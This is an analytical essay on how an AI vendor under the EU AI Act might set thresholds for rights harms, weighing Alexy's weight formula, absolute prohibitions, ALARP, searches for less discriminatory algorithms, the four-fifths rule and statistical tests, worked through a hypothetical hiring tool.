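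Alexy tests the approach on a German case about the satirical magazine *Titanic*, which had called a paraplegic reserve officer a "born murderer" and, in a later issue, a "cripple". A lower court ordered the magazine to pay him 12,000 marks. The Constitutional Court considered the award a serious interference with free expression, which Alexy scores as 4. "Born murderer" appeared among puns on people's names, so it was at most a moderate breach of the officer's rights, scored as 2, and expression prevailed. "Cripple" was a serious breach, also scored as 4, and the court let the damages for it stand despite the tie. Alexy goes further than the court and says that publicly humiliating a severely disabled man affects his dignity, and that hardly any reason could be strong enough to justify it.

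### Do the numbers add anything?

The philosopher Jürgen Habermas objected that there are no rational standards for weighing rights, so judges weigh them arbitrarily or out of habit. Bernhard Schlink, a constitutional lawyer, called the results subjective. Alexy replies that the formula's real premises are "not numbers but judgments", and that judges give reasons for those judgments. The formula shows which judgments need reasons, much as a syllogism shows which premises a conclusion depends on without proving them.

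That is a fair reason to write the grades down, but it doesn't justify doing arithmetic with them. The legal scholar Niels Petersen argued that an arbitrary choice of scale can decide the result. Borowski, in *On Apples and Oranges* (2013), answers that an ordinal ranking is enough because a judge only needs to know which side is weightier. He is right as long as each side has a single grade. But once each side's grade is multiplied by its reliability, relabelling the grades can change the outcome, as it can in a risk matrix.

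Alexy's own example of the German ban on cannabis shows the difficulty. The Constitutional Court upheld the ban although it found the legislature's factual assumptions no more than plausible. Alexy reasons backwards from the ruling. Public health can contribute at most 4 × 1/2 = 2, so the interference with liberty cannot have been more than moderate, or the ban would have been unconstitutional. But this depends on the labels:

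| Values for light, moderate, serious | Moderate, certain interference against a serious, plausible benefit | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 4 | 2 ÷ (4 × 1/2) = 1 | Stalemate |
| 1, 2, 3 | 2 ÷ (3 × 1/2) = 1.33 | The right prevails |
| 1, 3, 9 | 3 ÷ (9 × 1/2) = 0.67 | The benefit prevails |

A critic of the ruling could also keep Alexy's values, grade criminal punishment as a serious interference and conclude that the court was wrong. Riehm, another German critic, complains that Alexy's method of forming his scale is not transparent.

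The vendor's result of 4 is more secure than the cannabis result because relabelling cannot reverse it: the interference has the higher grade in both intensity and reliability. The vendor can rely on the formula in such cases and should otherwise treat it as a checklist.

### Lines that the legislature drew in advance

Article 5 of the AI Act bans certain practices outright, so companies can skip some of this weighing. *Prohibited AI Practices under the EU AI Act* (García Majado, 2025) explains the bans by the idea that using these systems always puts fundamental rights and EU values at risk. The first bans have applied since February 2025, but the rules for enforcing them took effect only in August 2026, according to the European Commission's review of the list.

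The ban on inferring emotions at work, which exempts medical and safety uses, shows how such a line works. Suppose the vendor adds a video interview that scores applicants' enthusiasm from their faces. The Commission's guidelines treat recruitment as part of the workplace, so the feature is illegal. It would still be illegal if the scores were 99 per cent accurate or if every applicant agreed to the interview. The vendor doesn't need a severity grade, a probability or a comparator to know this.

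Legislators still weighed reasons when they wrote the ban, and Gasiola and colleagues argue that the exceptions reflect this balancing. Lawyers call this definitional balancing, in which someone weighs the typical reasons once, in the abstract, and others apply the result without weighing again. Petersen likes its predictability. Borowski objects that in hard cases it can give the wrong result, with no way to correct it. For example, a shy applicant who would have done better with an emotion score than with a tired recruiter has no exception to invoke. For a company judging its own product, predictability seems worth that risk, because a firm that can reopen the question for each product has an incentive to decide that its own is an exception.

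Some bans in Article 5 are more absolute than others. The ban on building facial recognition databases by untargeted scraping of images, as quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5*, depends only on what the company does. The bans on manipulative systems and on systems that exploit people's age or disability apply only if the system causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. Gasiola and colleagues point out that someone must then estimate a probability.

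The newest bans go further in that direction. Radel-Cormann (2026) reports in *The 2026 revision of the AI Act* that since 2 December 2026, Article 5 has also covered systems that generate realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, and systems that generate child sexual abuse material. "Today the EU has drawn a red line," the MEP Michael McNamara said when negotiators agreed on the change (Khaleej Times, *European Union strikes deal to ban sexualised AI deepfakes*).

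The ban on tools built for this purpose is as firm as he suggested. The rule for general image generators is more complicated. The official text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), prohibits selling one if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards to prevent them reliably. Under a recital in the same regulation, reproduced in *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent such images or "sufficiently reduce" their likelihood.

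Suppose users of an image generator try 20,000 times a month to produce pictures that are absolutely banned, and its filters stop 99.9 per cent of these attempts. Twenty pictures still get through. The provider needs an acceptability threshold to decide whether that reduction is sufficient or whether it has broken the ban.

### What an absolute limit means when nothing is certain

The same problem arises in moral theory. In *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, Jackson and Smith (2006) imagine a skier who is about to cause several deaths, perhaps on purpose, and whom others can stop only by killing him. If killing an innocent person is absolutely wrong, how sure must they be that he is guilty before killing him? Huemer sets out three possible answers. Each has a counterpart for the vendor, whose rule might be that no recruiter may ever see an applicant's undisclosed illness.

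The vendor could forbid any chance of a violation, but then no software would pass, and neither would paper files, since somebody might leave one on a desk. The vendor could instead forbid only violations that are certain to happen, but that rule would almost never apply. Or it could set a probability of violation above which the rule holds whatever the benefits, and below which the benefits count.

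That third answer has a problem when risks add up. Suppose each application carries a one in a million chance of exposure and the vendor will not accept more than a 5 per cent chance of any exposure in a year. One retailer with 10,000 applications creates a chance of about 1 per cent. Five such retailers bring the total to 4.9 per cent, and a sixth brings it to 5.8 per cent. The limit therefore forbids the six contracts together, even though they are identical and each is acceptable by itself. Huemer gives the example of criminal justice, where a country that holds millions of trials will almost certainly punish some innocent people, however careful each jury is. If the limit applied to all the trials together, a jury's standard of proof would have to depend on how many cases other juries had already decided.

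One reply is to apply the limit to each person, since a person can object only to the risk she bears. Someone who applies once faces a one in a million risk however many retailers buy the tool, so one contract no longer affects whether another meets the limit. HSE's limits on individual risk work this way.

Huemer shows that this reply ignores how many people are put at risk. In his example, a soldier in a just war may not impose more than a 10 per cent risk on any innocent person. The soldier may not shoot one man who has a 10.1 per cent chance of being a civilian, but he may destroy one of ten cities chosen at random, because each inhabitant faces a risk of only 10 per cent. Likewise, a 1 per cent cap on individual risk would rule out a hiring tool that put a single applicant at a 1.1 per cent risk of exposure, but allow one that exposed 10,000 out of a million applicants every year. A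 second cap, on the number of people harmed, solves this problem, but the vendor then has to say how many violations a year it will tolerate, which an absolute rule was supposed to avoid.

Threshold deontologists accept that kind of compromise. They hold that a constraint binds only until enough is at stake. Huemer likewise favours giving every moral reason a finite weight and multiplying it by the probability that the reason applies. This handles risk smoothly, but he measures the weight by how much of some ordinary good it would take to outweigh the reason, and nobody knows that exchange rate for discrimination or loss of privacy.

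More recent work tries to keep the priority of rights without infinite weights. In *How to Model Lexical Priority*, Martin Smith (2025) compares options first on the harm that takes priority and uses lesser harms only to break ties. He would also allow a decision-maker to ignore a risk below some tiny probability, but he shows how easily someone can abuse that permission. If a heap of painkillers contains one poisoned pill, the chance of picking it may be just small enough to ignore. With ten poisoned pills, the chance is ten times higher and should count. But if each poisoned pill is listed as a separate outcome, each chance is again small enough to ignore. A vendor could do the same by setting separate limits for the risks of exposing a pregnancy, a cancer and a depression.

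Smith's solution is to judge whether a risk is negligible by how abnormal the outcome would be instead of how improbable it is. An outcome is abnormal if it would call for an explanation. Listing ten poisoned pills separately doesn't make picking any of them more abnormal, so it no longer makes the risk negligible.

If a recruiter can see a health inference only after both an access control and an alarm have failed, something has gone wrong that needs explaining. If a language model mentions a pregnancy in one summary in 10,000 while everything works as designed, the exposure is rare but normal. Smith does not discuss software, and people can disagree about what needs explaining. Still, on his account "never" can mean that the harm does not happen unless something breaks, which is a standard a real product could meet.

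### Why scoring rights is itself contested

Gasiola and colleagues cite work by the legal scholars Karen Yeung and Lee Bygrave, among others, to support the argument that measuring the value of a fundamental right is a contradiction in terms. On this view, a score implies that enough of something else could make up for the loss of a right, which a right is supposed to rule out. More data would not solve that problem. The objection would apply to a vendor that decided to score all rights risks because it found that every prohibition still needs a threshold.

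Orwat and colleagues object on more practical grounds that someone must choose what a right protects before anyone can measure a risk to it, and reasonable people choose differently. Common privacy metrics treat privacy as secrecy or anonymity. German law also connects it with the freedom to form one's own identity and to act without fear of how others will use one's data, so a system can score well on secrecy while damaging those freedoms. Fairness metrics mostly compare groups, so they don't capture the complaint of a person who wanted someone to consider her own circumstances. They also don't address whether an automated system should be making the decision at all.

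Dignity, the right with the best claim to be absolute, is no easier to apply. German courts ask whether someone has been treated as a mere object, but Orwat and colleagues found that nobody had yet worked out what this means for automated decisions. Most data processing involves sorting people by numbers, so reading the test literally would ban nearly all of it. Orwat and colleagues propose defining in advance the conditions under which automated decisions are forbidden. Candidates include decisions whose criteria and weightings the organisation cannot explain to the person affected, and decisions about goods that people need for a decent life.

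This objection seems more useful to a vendor than the claim of contradiction, because the vendor can respond to it by writing a list of forbidden conditions. The AI Act requires a judgement about residual risk whether or not the idea is coherent.

### Writing a "never" that someone can test

A list of absolute prohibitions works best when it forbids actions and design choices, because an auditor can check for them directly. For example, an auditor can check the rule "No field, score or log contains a health inference" by reading the code and searching the database. Testing alone cannot establish an outcome such as "The tool never reveals an illness". The vendor would need about 3 million test applications without a single failure to show with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below one in a million, and that would still not show that the rate is zero.

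Orwat and colleagues describe a case in which Finland's National Non-Discrimination and Equality Tribunal imposed such a limit, prohibiting a lender from using protected characteristics in automated credit decisions. Whether a scoring system uses sex as an input is a yes-or-no question. The tribunal also criticised the practice of judging one person's creditworthiness from statistics about other people.

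The vendor should also say in advance what it will do after a breach. If a health inference turns up in a log, the vendor should withdraw the feature until it has found the cause. Treating the breach as one of five permitted each year would turn the prohibition back into a quota.

For the hiring tool, the rules might look like this:

| Harm | A "never" that an auditor can check | What remains a matter of degree |
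|---|---|---|
| Privacy | The tool neither stores nor displays health inferences | How much a recruiter can guess from the CV |
| Discrimination | The scoring does not use sex or pregnancy as an input | The gap between 22 per cent of men and 17 per cent of women |
| Manipulation | The chat assistant shows no deadline that is missing from the retailer's records | The pressure that a genuine deadline creates |
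| Epistemic harm | No score falls because a company register lacks a match | How fairly a summary describes an applicant |

The middle column removes the fake countdown and the secret inferences without measuring either. The right-hand column is harder, as the discrimination row shows. Removing sex from the inputs does not close the gap, because career breaks and part-time work can stand in for sex. The vendor cannot forbid all gaps either, because even a lottery would break that rule almost every year. If all 10,000 applicants had the same 20 per cent chance, the rates for men and women would still differ by more than 0.8 percentage points in about one year out of three. The actual gap of 5 points is far too large to be luck, but a prohibition does not establish how much smaller it must become, or whether the retailer's recruiters would do any better without the tool.

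## Setting the line by comparison with an alternative

If the tool leaves 120 equally qualified women off the shortlist and recruiters working by hand would have left off 192, the retailer can tell that the tool does less of the same harm without deciding how bad it is to lose a place. A crude count is enough to rank two options if it measures both in the same way and a higher count is reliably worse. The method fails when one option causes more discrimination and the other a greater loss of privacy, because the retailer then again needs an exchange rate between the two harms.

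### One tool and four comparators

A comparator is the alternative that a developer judges a system against. Suppose the vendor has an archive of 10,000 applications that recruiters once sorted by hand. It runs the tool, the tool's previous version and the best rival product on this archive, and each of the three forwards 2,000 applicants.

| Comparator | Men forwarded (of 6,000) | Women forwarded (of 4,000) | Women's shortfall | Verdict on the tool's shortfall of 120 |
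|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiters working by hand | 1,392 | 608 | 192 | Pass |
| Previous version | 1,296 | 704 | 96 | Fail |
| Best rival product | 1,248 | 752 | 48 | Fail |

The fourth possible comparator is what would happen without the tool. For shortlisting, that means going back to the recruiters, so the tool passes, as in the first row. This comparator is much stricter for other harms. Nobody would have searched 10,000 applications for signs of illness without the tool, so the retailer has to compare its 300 health inferences with a number close to zero.

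Comparing the tool with the recruiters shows whether women would be better off if the retailer switched to it today, while comparing it with the previous version shows whether an update has made things worse. The rival product shows that a smaller shortfall is technically possible, which matters under Article 9. Vendors should name their comparator and give reasons for it before testing, because a vendor that chooses after seeing the results can usually find one that lets the tool pass.

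The comparison should also use the same applications for every option. If two identical tools sorted applicants from two different years, chance alone would make their gaps between men and women differ by a percentage point or more nearly four times in ten. A one-point difference is as large as the difference between the tool and its previous version.

Comparing each version only with the last one also lets small increases in harm add up. If the vendor accepts five more lost places per update as too few to matter, ten updates can add fifty. Comparing every version with the same fixed reference version prevents this.

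### "As far as possible" or as far as is reasonable

Comparing a system with an alternative shows which is better, but a provider also has to know when it may stop improving its system. The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act required providers to eliminate or reduce risks "as far as possible" through design, taking the state of the art into account. Fraser and Bello y Villarino argued in *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act* (2023) that this was unworkable, because a provider can always add one more safeguard.

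The evidence comes from medical devices. EU device law also uses the phrase "as far as possible", but defines it as reducing risk without harming the balance of benefit and risk. The proposal borrowed the phrase and left out the definition. In 2010 the Commission had objected to the European version of ISO 14971 because it treated "as far as possible" like "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), the British approach that takes cost into account. Later wording excluded economic considerations. The bodies that certify devices then reported uncertainty about when manufacturers could stop reducing risk, and some consultants advised clients to put their cost calculations in a separate document.

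In practice, assessors came to accept state-of-the-art safeguards as proof that a manufacturer had done everything possible. But the Commission defined the state of the art for AI as a "developed stage of technical capability", which need not include the latest research. Fraser and Bello y Villarino call this definition so vague that it is circular, since it is unclear whether standards must follow the state of the art or determine it. Suppose five rival hiring tools produce shortfalls of 48, 110, 130, 140 and 150 women. Another tool with a shortfall of 120 passes if the state of the art means ordinary good practice, but fails by 72 places if it means the best product on sale.

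Fraser and Bello y Villarino preferred the standard of reasonableness that courts apply in negligence cases. A court considers how likely the harm was, how severe it would be, what a precaution would have cost and how much the precaution would have reduced the usefulness of the activity. A speed limit of five kilometres per hour would save lives but defeat the purpose of driving. Similarly, guidance on medical devices does not require a manufacturer to make an electrosurgical tool safer by reducing its power until it no longer works.

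Reasonableness can also be the stricter test, because a system may remain too dangerous for its benefit even after its provider has done everything possible to reduce the risk. Under this test, nobody should release such a system. Fraser and Bello y Villarino also suggested ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable") as a compromise, because it generally lets a company omit only measures whose burden is grossly disproportionate to the risk. Some practitioners require a larger disproportion as the risk grows.

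For rights harms, though, the "grossly disproportionate" test again runs into the lack of a common unit. If a change to the tool costs 30,000 euros and restores three women's places, break-even analysis gives a price of 10,000 euros per place, but somebody must still decide whether that is too much. Comparison with past spending helps a little. A vendor that has already paid 500 euros per place for one improvement will struggle to explain why it refused the next one at 600.

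### What the final Article 9 kept

The final article combines proposals from the European Parliament and the Council of the EU, which represents the member states. According to the official text on the European Commission's page, providers must reduce risks through design "in as far as technically feasible", which was Parliament's wording. Parliament also supplied the phrase "appropriate and targeted" for the measures a provider adopts. The Council proposed limiting the duty to risks that a provider can reasonably reduce. The final article omits Parliament's proposals that risks be "reasonably judged" acceptable, that providers weigh measures against the system's benefits, and that they involve outside stakeholders where relevant.

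Legal scholars disagree about whether this lets providers consider cost. Teichmann, in *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*, a 2026 article from the London School of Economics, reads Article 9 as a form of ALARP: a provider must keep reducing a risk until the next step would be grossly disproportionate to what it achieves, and must be able to explain why the remaining risk is acceptable. He thinks bias amounting to systematic discrimination would probably fail this test.

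Teichmann's reading is workable, but the Act's text only partly supports it. He treats "as far as possible", a phrase that remains elsewhere in the Act, as equivalent to ALARP, and the Commission rejected that equivalence for medical devices. He also relies on the "appropriate balance" in Article 9(4), which can equally mean a balance among the Act's own requirements, such as accuracy and data quality, rather than between risk and expense. A vendor therefore has a strong case for leaving out a design change that nobody knows how to make, but a weaker one if its only reason is the price.

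He also wants stricter controls for more severe harms. An AI system that triages emergency patients might need a person who can step in immediately, while periodic audits and an override might be enough for a CV-screening tool. For the retailer, the audits matter far more than the override, because a recruiter who can overrule the tool sees one applicant at a time and would not notice the shortfall.

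### The less discriminatory alternative

American discrimination law contains a more precise comparative test. Under disparate impact, a neutral practice can be unlawful because it falls more heavily on a protected group. Courts generally follow three steps, which *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (2025) sets out for employment. First, the claimant shows that the practice leads to systematically different outcomes. The employer may then answer that the practice serves an important and legitimate business goal. The claimant can still win by showing that the employer could have met the same goal with less disparate impact and without undue hardship.

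Machine learning makes such alternatives easier to find. Developers who train a model twice on the same data, changing only the random starting point, can get two equally accurate models that select different people. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) concludes that a model with a disparate impact almost always has a less discriminatory alternative that performs equally well.

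A vendor can search for one before release:

1. Fix the data, the outcome to predict and the lowest acceptable accuracy.
2. Train many models, varying the random seed, the training sample or the inputs.
3. Discard every model below the accuracy floor.
4. Measure the gap between groups on data that the models have not seen, and keep the model with the smallest gap.
5. Measure that model again on fresh data, because the best of a hundred results is partly luck.
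6. Stop when another model is unlikely to help enough to justify its cost.

The last step worried firms because a search could go on forever. *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Hays, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) gives a rule for when to stop. If training one more model costs *c*, and a one-unit reduction in the gap is worth *b*, the developer may stop once the expected reduction from the next model is no more than *c ÷ b*. The developer doesn't know that expected reduction, so the paper's algorithm calculates an upper bound on it that holds with high probability. On public credit and housing data, the gain from each extra model fell to hundredths of a percent after about 60 models, and in several cases it became extremely small after fewer than ten.

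The value *b* is again a price for discrimination. On the retailer's figures, narrowing the gap by a hundredth of a percentage point restores about a quarter of one woman's place a year. If the next model would narrow the gap by that much and a vendor refuses to spend 100 euros on it, the vendor values a place at less than about 420 euros. If the vendor sells the same model to fifty such retailers, the 100 euros would restore 12 places, and refusing would value each at less than about 8 euros. Hays and colleagues let the developer choose *b*, so a court that receives their certificate should examine that choice first.

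### How much accuracy to give up

*What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas, 2024) shows how little it proves to argue, as some firms will, that a smaller gap always reduces accuracy. The paper measures a system's usefulness as the share of suitable people it selects minus the share of unsuitable people it selects, with the second share weighted by how serious such mistakes are.

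Suitable applicants might make up 30 per cent of 6,000 men and 25 per cent of 4,000 women. A perfect system would then score 1 and have a gap of 5 percentage points. Selecting 200 unsuitable women as well would close the gap. There are 7,200 unsuitable applicants, so if both shares have equal weight, the score would drop by 200 ÷ 7,200, to about 0.97. Any system that scores below 0.97 therefore has, in theory, an alternative with no gap that is at least as useful. Real hiring tools score far below that. The retailer's male and female applicants are equally qualified, so a perfect system would have no gap there.

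The calculation assumes that someone already knows who is suitable, which limits its use in practice. Laufer and colleagues also prove that finding the least discriminatory system is computationally intractable in general, although a firm with full information can efficiently get close to it. In one experiment, they retrained a model up to 100 times on resampled census data. Picking the model with the smallest gap reduced disparity on unseen data, on average, with no loss of usefulness.

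They warn against judging an alternative only by its results on existing data. A claimant could present a model that has memorised past applicants and scores perfectly on accuracy and equality, but would be useless for new ones. Their definition therefore requires a reasonable projection that the alternative will be at least as accurate and have a significantly smaller gap.

Suppose the vendor's search produces three candidates:

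| Model | Suitable people among the 2,000 forwarded | Women's shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| Current tool | 1,600 | 120 |
| A | 1,600 | 72 |
| B | 1,580 | 36 |
| C | 1,400 | 0 |

Model A is better than the current tool on any reading. Model B restores another 36 places but loses 20 suitable candidates, and whether the vendor must accept that loss depends on the jurisdiction. The New Jersey Division on Civil Rights' *Rules Pertaining to Disparate Impact Discrimination* (2025) dropped the requirement that an alternative be "equally effective", so an alternative may be somewhat costlier or less efficient. Model B would probably qualify there, though in a hiring case the claimant would have to identify it. In housing and housing finance cases, the respondent, such as a lender, must instead prove that no less discriminatory alternative exists. One reason, Mayer Brown (2025) explains, is that claimants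 have little insight into lenders' automated tools. Model C restores the last 36 places but loses another 180 suitable candidates, and the New Jersey rules do not specify how much loss is too much.

Federal policy is moving the other way. In June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which advises the US government on law, concluded that the federal employment regulator had applied disparate impact unconstitutionally. Under its opinion, claimants would have to identify an equally effective alternative (The Employer Handbook, *The DOJ Called the EEOC’s Disparate Impact Guidelines Unconstitutional*, 2026), and this requirement would rule out Model B. The opinion does not end private or state-law claims (National Law Review, *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution*, 2026). In credit, a federal rule removed the disparate impact test from July 2026 (Cooley,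 *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*). Two organisations sued over the change in October (Rouzer, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, 2026). A vendor can still run the search wherever it operates, and in Europe the results would be good evidence of what is technically feasible.

### Who sets the benchmark, and how many people it affects

The firms being judged largely determine the state of the art. Fraser and Bello y Villarino cite Google's announcement that it would "recalibrate" the level of AI risk it was willing to accept, which they attribute to competition from OpenAI. If leading firms all loosen their standards, the benchmark loosens too. Teichmann instead expects acceptable residual risk to shrink as methods improve, but that depends on firms adopting the better methods. Fraser and Bello y Villarino want regulators to guide these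 judgements, with input from the people affected. Searching for alternatives also offers some protection, because one better model is enough to show that a whole industry could do more.

Scale is a harder problem, because a vendor can repeat across a country the same bias that one recruiter applies to a few hundred applicants. Suppose a woman applies to ten retailers, each of which forwards 17 per cent of women. If ten recruiters decide independently, she has an 84 per cent chance of being forwarded at least once. If all ten retailers use the same tool and it scores her the same way each time, her chance is 17 per cent. Comparing error rates per decision would show no difference between the two arrangements.

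Defenders of automation reply that a vendor can test one tool and correct it everywhere, which nobody can do with thousands of recruiters. This helps only if the vendor looks for the fault and fixes it. Recruiters also share prejudices, so their decisions are less independent than the calculation assumes. Even so, a vendor should compare its tool with recruiters on the rate of harm per decision, the number of people harmed across all its customers, and how often the same person loses. Since ALARP can require more as the risk grows, a widely used tool should also meet a stricter limit.

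The most familiar objection is that a worse status quo produces a more lenient limit. If the retailer's recruiters had left out 300 women instead of 192, a tool with a shortfall of 250 would pass. Past bias can also distort the accuracy floor. If the vendor defines "suitable" candidates as those the recruiters rated highly, a model that treats women fairly may look inaccurate.

One reply is that refusing an imperfect tool also harms people. If the retailer kept its recruiters because the tool's shortfall of 120 is too high, another 72 women would lose their places every year. This is a good reason to switch while the vendor works on something better, but it does not make a shortfall of 120 acceptable. The retailer could approve the tool for a limited period and require the next version to match the best rival. But every product on the market might discriminate badly. The best of them would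 then pass any comparison, and only a fixed limit on the gap could rule it out.

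## Disparity thresholds for discrimination

A disparity threshold is a fixed limit on how much outcomes or errors can differ between groups and still count as a pass. The best-known example is the four-fifths rule, which American regulators have applied to hiring since the 1970s. Developers later copied it into software for other decisions, including mortgage lending.

### The four-fifths rule

In 1972 a panel of specialists advising California's Fair Employment Practice Commission put an 80 per cent test into the state's guidelines on choosing employees. Four federal agencies, led by the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), adopted the test nationally in the EEOC's *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978). It uses one calculation:

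**impact ratio = a group's selection rate ÷ the selection rate of the group with the highest rate**

The agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of "adverse impact", their term for disparate impact. The retailer's tool forwards 17 per cent of women and 22 per cent of men, so its ratio is 17 ÷ 22 = 0.77 and it fails. With 2,000 places to fill, it would pass if it forwarded 696 women instead of 680, which would still leave a shortfall of 104 women a year.

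*The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (Watkins, McKenna and Chen, 2022) reprints the exceptions in the rule's full text. A smaller difference can still count as adverse impact if it is significant "in both statistical and practical terms", or if the employer has discouraged some groups from applying. A larger difference may not count if it rests on small numbers, or if a special recruitment drive brought in an unusual pool of applicants. If the numbers are too small to be reliable, the agencies can look at a longer period or at the same procedure used elsewhere. The Guidelines cover race, sex and ethnic group but not age or disability.

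In 1979 the agencies illustrated the problem of small numbers with an employer who hires 3 of 20 men and 1 of 10 women. The ratio of the women's hiring rate to the men's is 0.67, which fails the four-fifths rule. If the employer had hired one more woman and one fewer man, the women's rate would have been twice the men's.

### Size and significance

A significance test asks whether chance could easily explain a difference. For two groups, the usual calculation is:

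**z = (p₁ − p₂) ÷ √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]**

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two groups' selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are their numbers of applicants, and p is the selection rate for both groups combined. The denominator is the standard error, roughly the gap that chance tends to produce when applicants from both groups are equally likely to be selected. By convention, statisticians call a gap significant if z is above 1.96 or below −1.96, because chance alone produces a gap that large only one time in twenty.

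The ratio and the test can give opposite answers:

| Selected from each group | Ratio | Four-fifths rule | z | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 of 20 and 7 of 20 | 0.70 | Fail | 1.0 | No |
| 25,000 of 50,000 and 24,000 of 50,000 | 0.96 | Pass | 6.3 | Yes |

In the first case, the gap is 15 percentage points and the standard error is 15.6, so chance would produce a gap at least this large about one time in three. In the second, the gap is only 2 points, but the standard error is 0.32. Chance would almost never produce a gap that large, so something about the procedure or the applicants must explain the 1,000 lost places. The ratio measures the size of a gap, while z measures the strength of the evidence for it. Neither measures whether losing 1,000 places is acceptable.

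American courts have tended to prefer the statistical test. In *Castaneda v. Partida* (1977), the Supreme Court considered a Texas county where Mexican Americans made up 79 per cent of the population but only 339 of the 870 people called for grand jury service. A random draw would have produced about 688, with a standard deviation of 12, so the shortfall was 29 standard deviations. The court suggested that a shortfall of more than "two or three" would cast doubt on whether the draw was random. Watkins and colleagues note that even standard tests sometimes give conflicting results, as those run by two experts did in a 2016 case against San Francisco.

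Statistical significance depends heavily on the number of applications. A small retailer with 200 applications, the same tool and the same 5-point gap would get a z of 0.9 and see nothing wrong. The combined results of fifty such retailers would give a z of 6.1. A vendor should test its customers' combined results, because each customer alone may have too little data.

### Who gets the benefit of the doubt

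An auditor can combine size and evidence by calculating the range of ratios that fits the data at 95 per cent confidence. For the four options that the retailer compared on its archive of 10,000 applications, the ranges are:

| Option | Ratio | 95 per cent range | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiters working by hand | 0.66 | 0.60 to 0.71 | 9.8 |
| Current tool | 0.77 | 0.71 to 0.84 | 6.1 |
| Previous version | 0.81 | 0.75 to 0.88 | 4.9 |
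| Best rival product | 0.90 | 0.83 to 0.98 | 2.4 |

All four gaps are significant, so a rule against any significant gap would reject even the best rival. With a limit of 0.8, the result for the middle two options, the current tool and the previous version, depends on who has the burden of proof. Both pass if a critic must show that the ratio is below 0.8, but if the vendor must show that it is above 0.8, both fail and only the rival passes.

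Since Article 9 leaves the judgement to the provider, it seems right to put the burden on the vendor. A vendor with a wide range of plausible ratios then fails until it has tested more, but would pass an ordinary significance test.

Ferrara's doctoral thesis, *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Graz University of Technology, 2026), proposes replacing single scores with tests that adapt to group size. The method uses a standard large-sample test for big groups and Bayesian inference for small ones. It also reports the smallest disparity the data could reveal, and Ferrara calls the range below that size a "no-power zone". He found that conventional scores often flag noise in small groups, while fixed thresholds miss real disparities in large ones.

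Suppose 40 of the retailer's applicants are women over 60 and the tool forwards 4 of them. Their rate of 10 per cent is less than half the men's, but z is only 1.8. Reporting the no-power zone helps readers avoid mistaking this lack of evidence for a finding of no discrimination. But it does not help the 40 women, and people who belong to several disadvantaged groups at once are the most likely to be in such small samples.

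A partial remedy, which works for software but not for recruiters, is for the vendor to write thousands of artificial CVs that differ only in the applicant's age and sex and run them all through the tool. This gives a precise answer within hours, but it only catches bias that those changes trigger. It would miss a penalty for career breaks unless the artificial CVs contained such breaks as often as real ones do. A vendor that tests many small groups will also get some false alarms by chance.

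### Selected, rejected or ranked

A company can sometimes turn a fail into a pass by comparing acceptance rates instead of rejection rates. If a procedure accepts 96 per cent of one group and 90 per cent of another, the ratio of acceptance rates is 0.94, which passes comfortably. But the same procedure rejects 4 per cent of the first group and 10 per cent of the second, so people in the second group are two and a half times as likely to be rejected. Dividing the smaller rejection rate by the larger gives 0.40, which fails.

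*Jones v. City of Boston* (2014) concerned the city's drug tests of police officers' hair. About 1.3 per cent of Black officers and cadets tested positive for cocaine, compared with just under 0.3 per cent of white ones, so the ratio of pass rates was about 0.99. A federal appeals court nevertheless found that the statistically significant difference was enough for an initial showing of disparate impact, and declined to treat the four-fifths rule as a bar to the claim.

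The switch has the opposite effect for the retailer, whose tool fails on selection rates with a ratio of 0.77. The tool rejects 78 per cent of men and 83 per cent of women, a ratio of 0.94, so a vendor that reported rejection rates could claim to be well within the rule. The Guidelines specify selection rates, which makes sense when few people get something valuable. The rate of the bad outcome shows the disparity better when that outcome is rare, as with account suspensions or fraud alerts.

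The ratio also changes with the number of people selected. Suppose the tool gives every applicant a score, and the scores of men and women follow bell curves of the same width, with the women's curve slightly lower. Keeping that difference fixed at the level that produces 22 and 17 per cent gives these results:

| Share of all applicants forwarded | Ratio of women's rate to men's |
|---|---|
| Top 50 per cent | 0.86 |
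| Top 20 per cent | 0.77 |
| Top 5 per cent | 0.68 |

The tool's bias is the same in all three rows. A vendor that tested with a cut-off at the top half would pass, but a customer that then interviewed only the top twentieth would fail badly. The threshold therefore needs to specify the cut-off that customers actually use.

### When fairness measures conflict

Selection rates are only one thing to compare. Regoli, Castelnovo and colleagues (2023), in *Fair Enough?*, describe several families of measure, and three of them matter most for setting a threshold:

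- **Selection rates.** The tool selects the same share of each group.
- **Error rates.** It misses the same share of suitable people in each group (the miss rate), and wrongly selects the same share of unsuitable people (the false-positive rate).
- **Calibration.** A given score means the same thing in each group. For a yes-or-no tool, this comes down to precision, the share of selected people who are suitable.

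These measures conflict when the groups have different base rates, meaning that different shares of them are suitable. Take two groups of 1,000 people, with base rates of 0.5 and 0.3, and a tool with a precision of 0.8 and a miss rate of 0.2 in both:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable people | 500 | 300 |
| Suitable people selected | 400 | 240 |
| All people selected | 500 | 300 |
| Unsuitable people selected | 100 of 500 | 60 of 700 |
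| False-positive rate | 0.20 | 0.086 |

Once the first two measures are equal, arithmetic fixes the third. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova published the general formula in 2017:

**false-positive rate = base rate ÷ (1 − base rate) × (1 − precision) ÷ precision × (1 − miss rate)**

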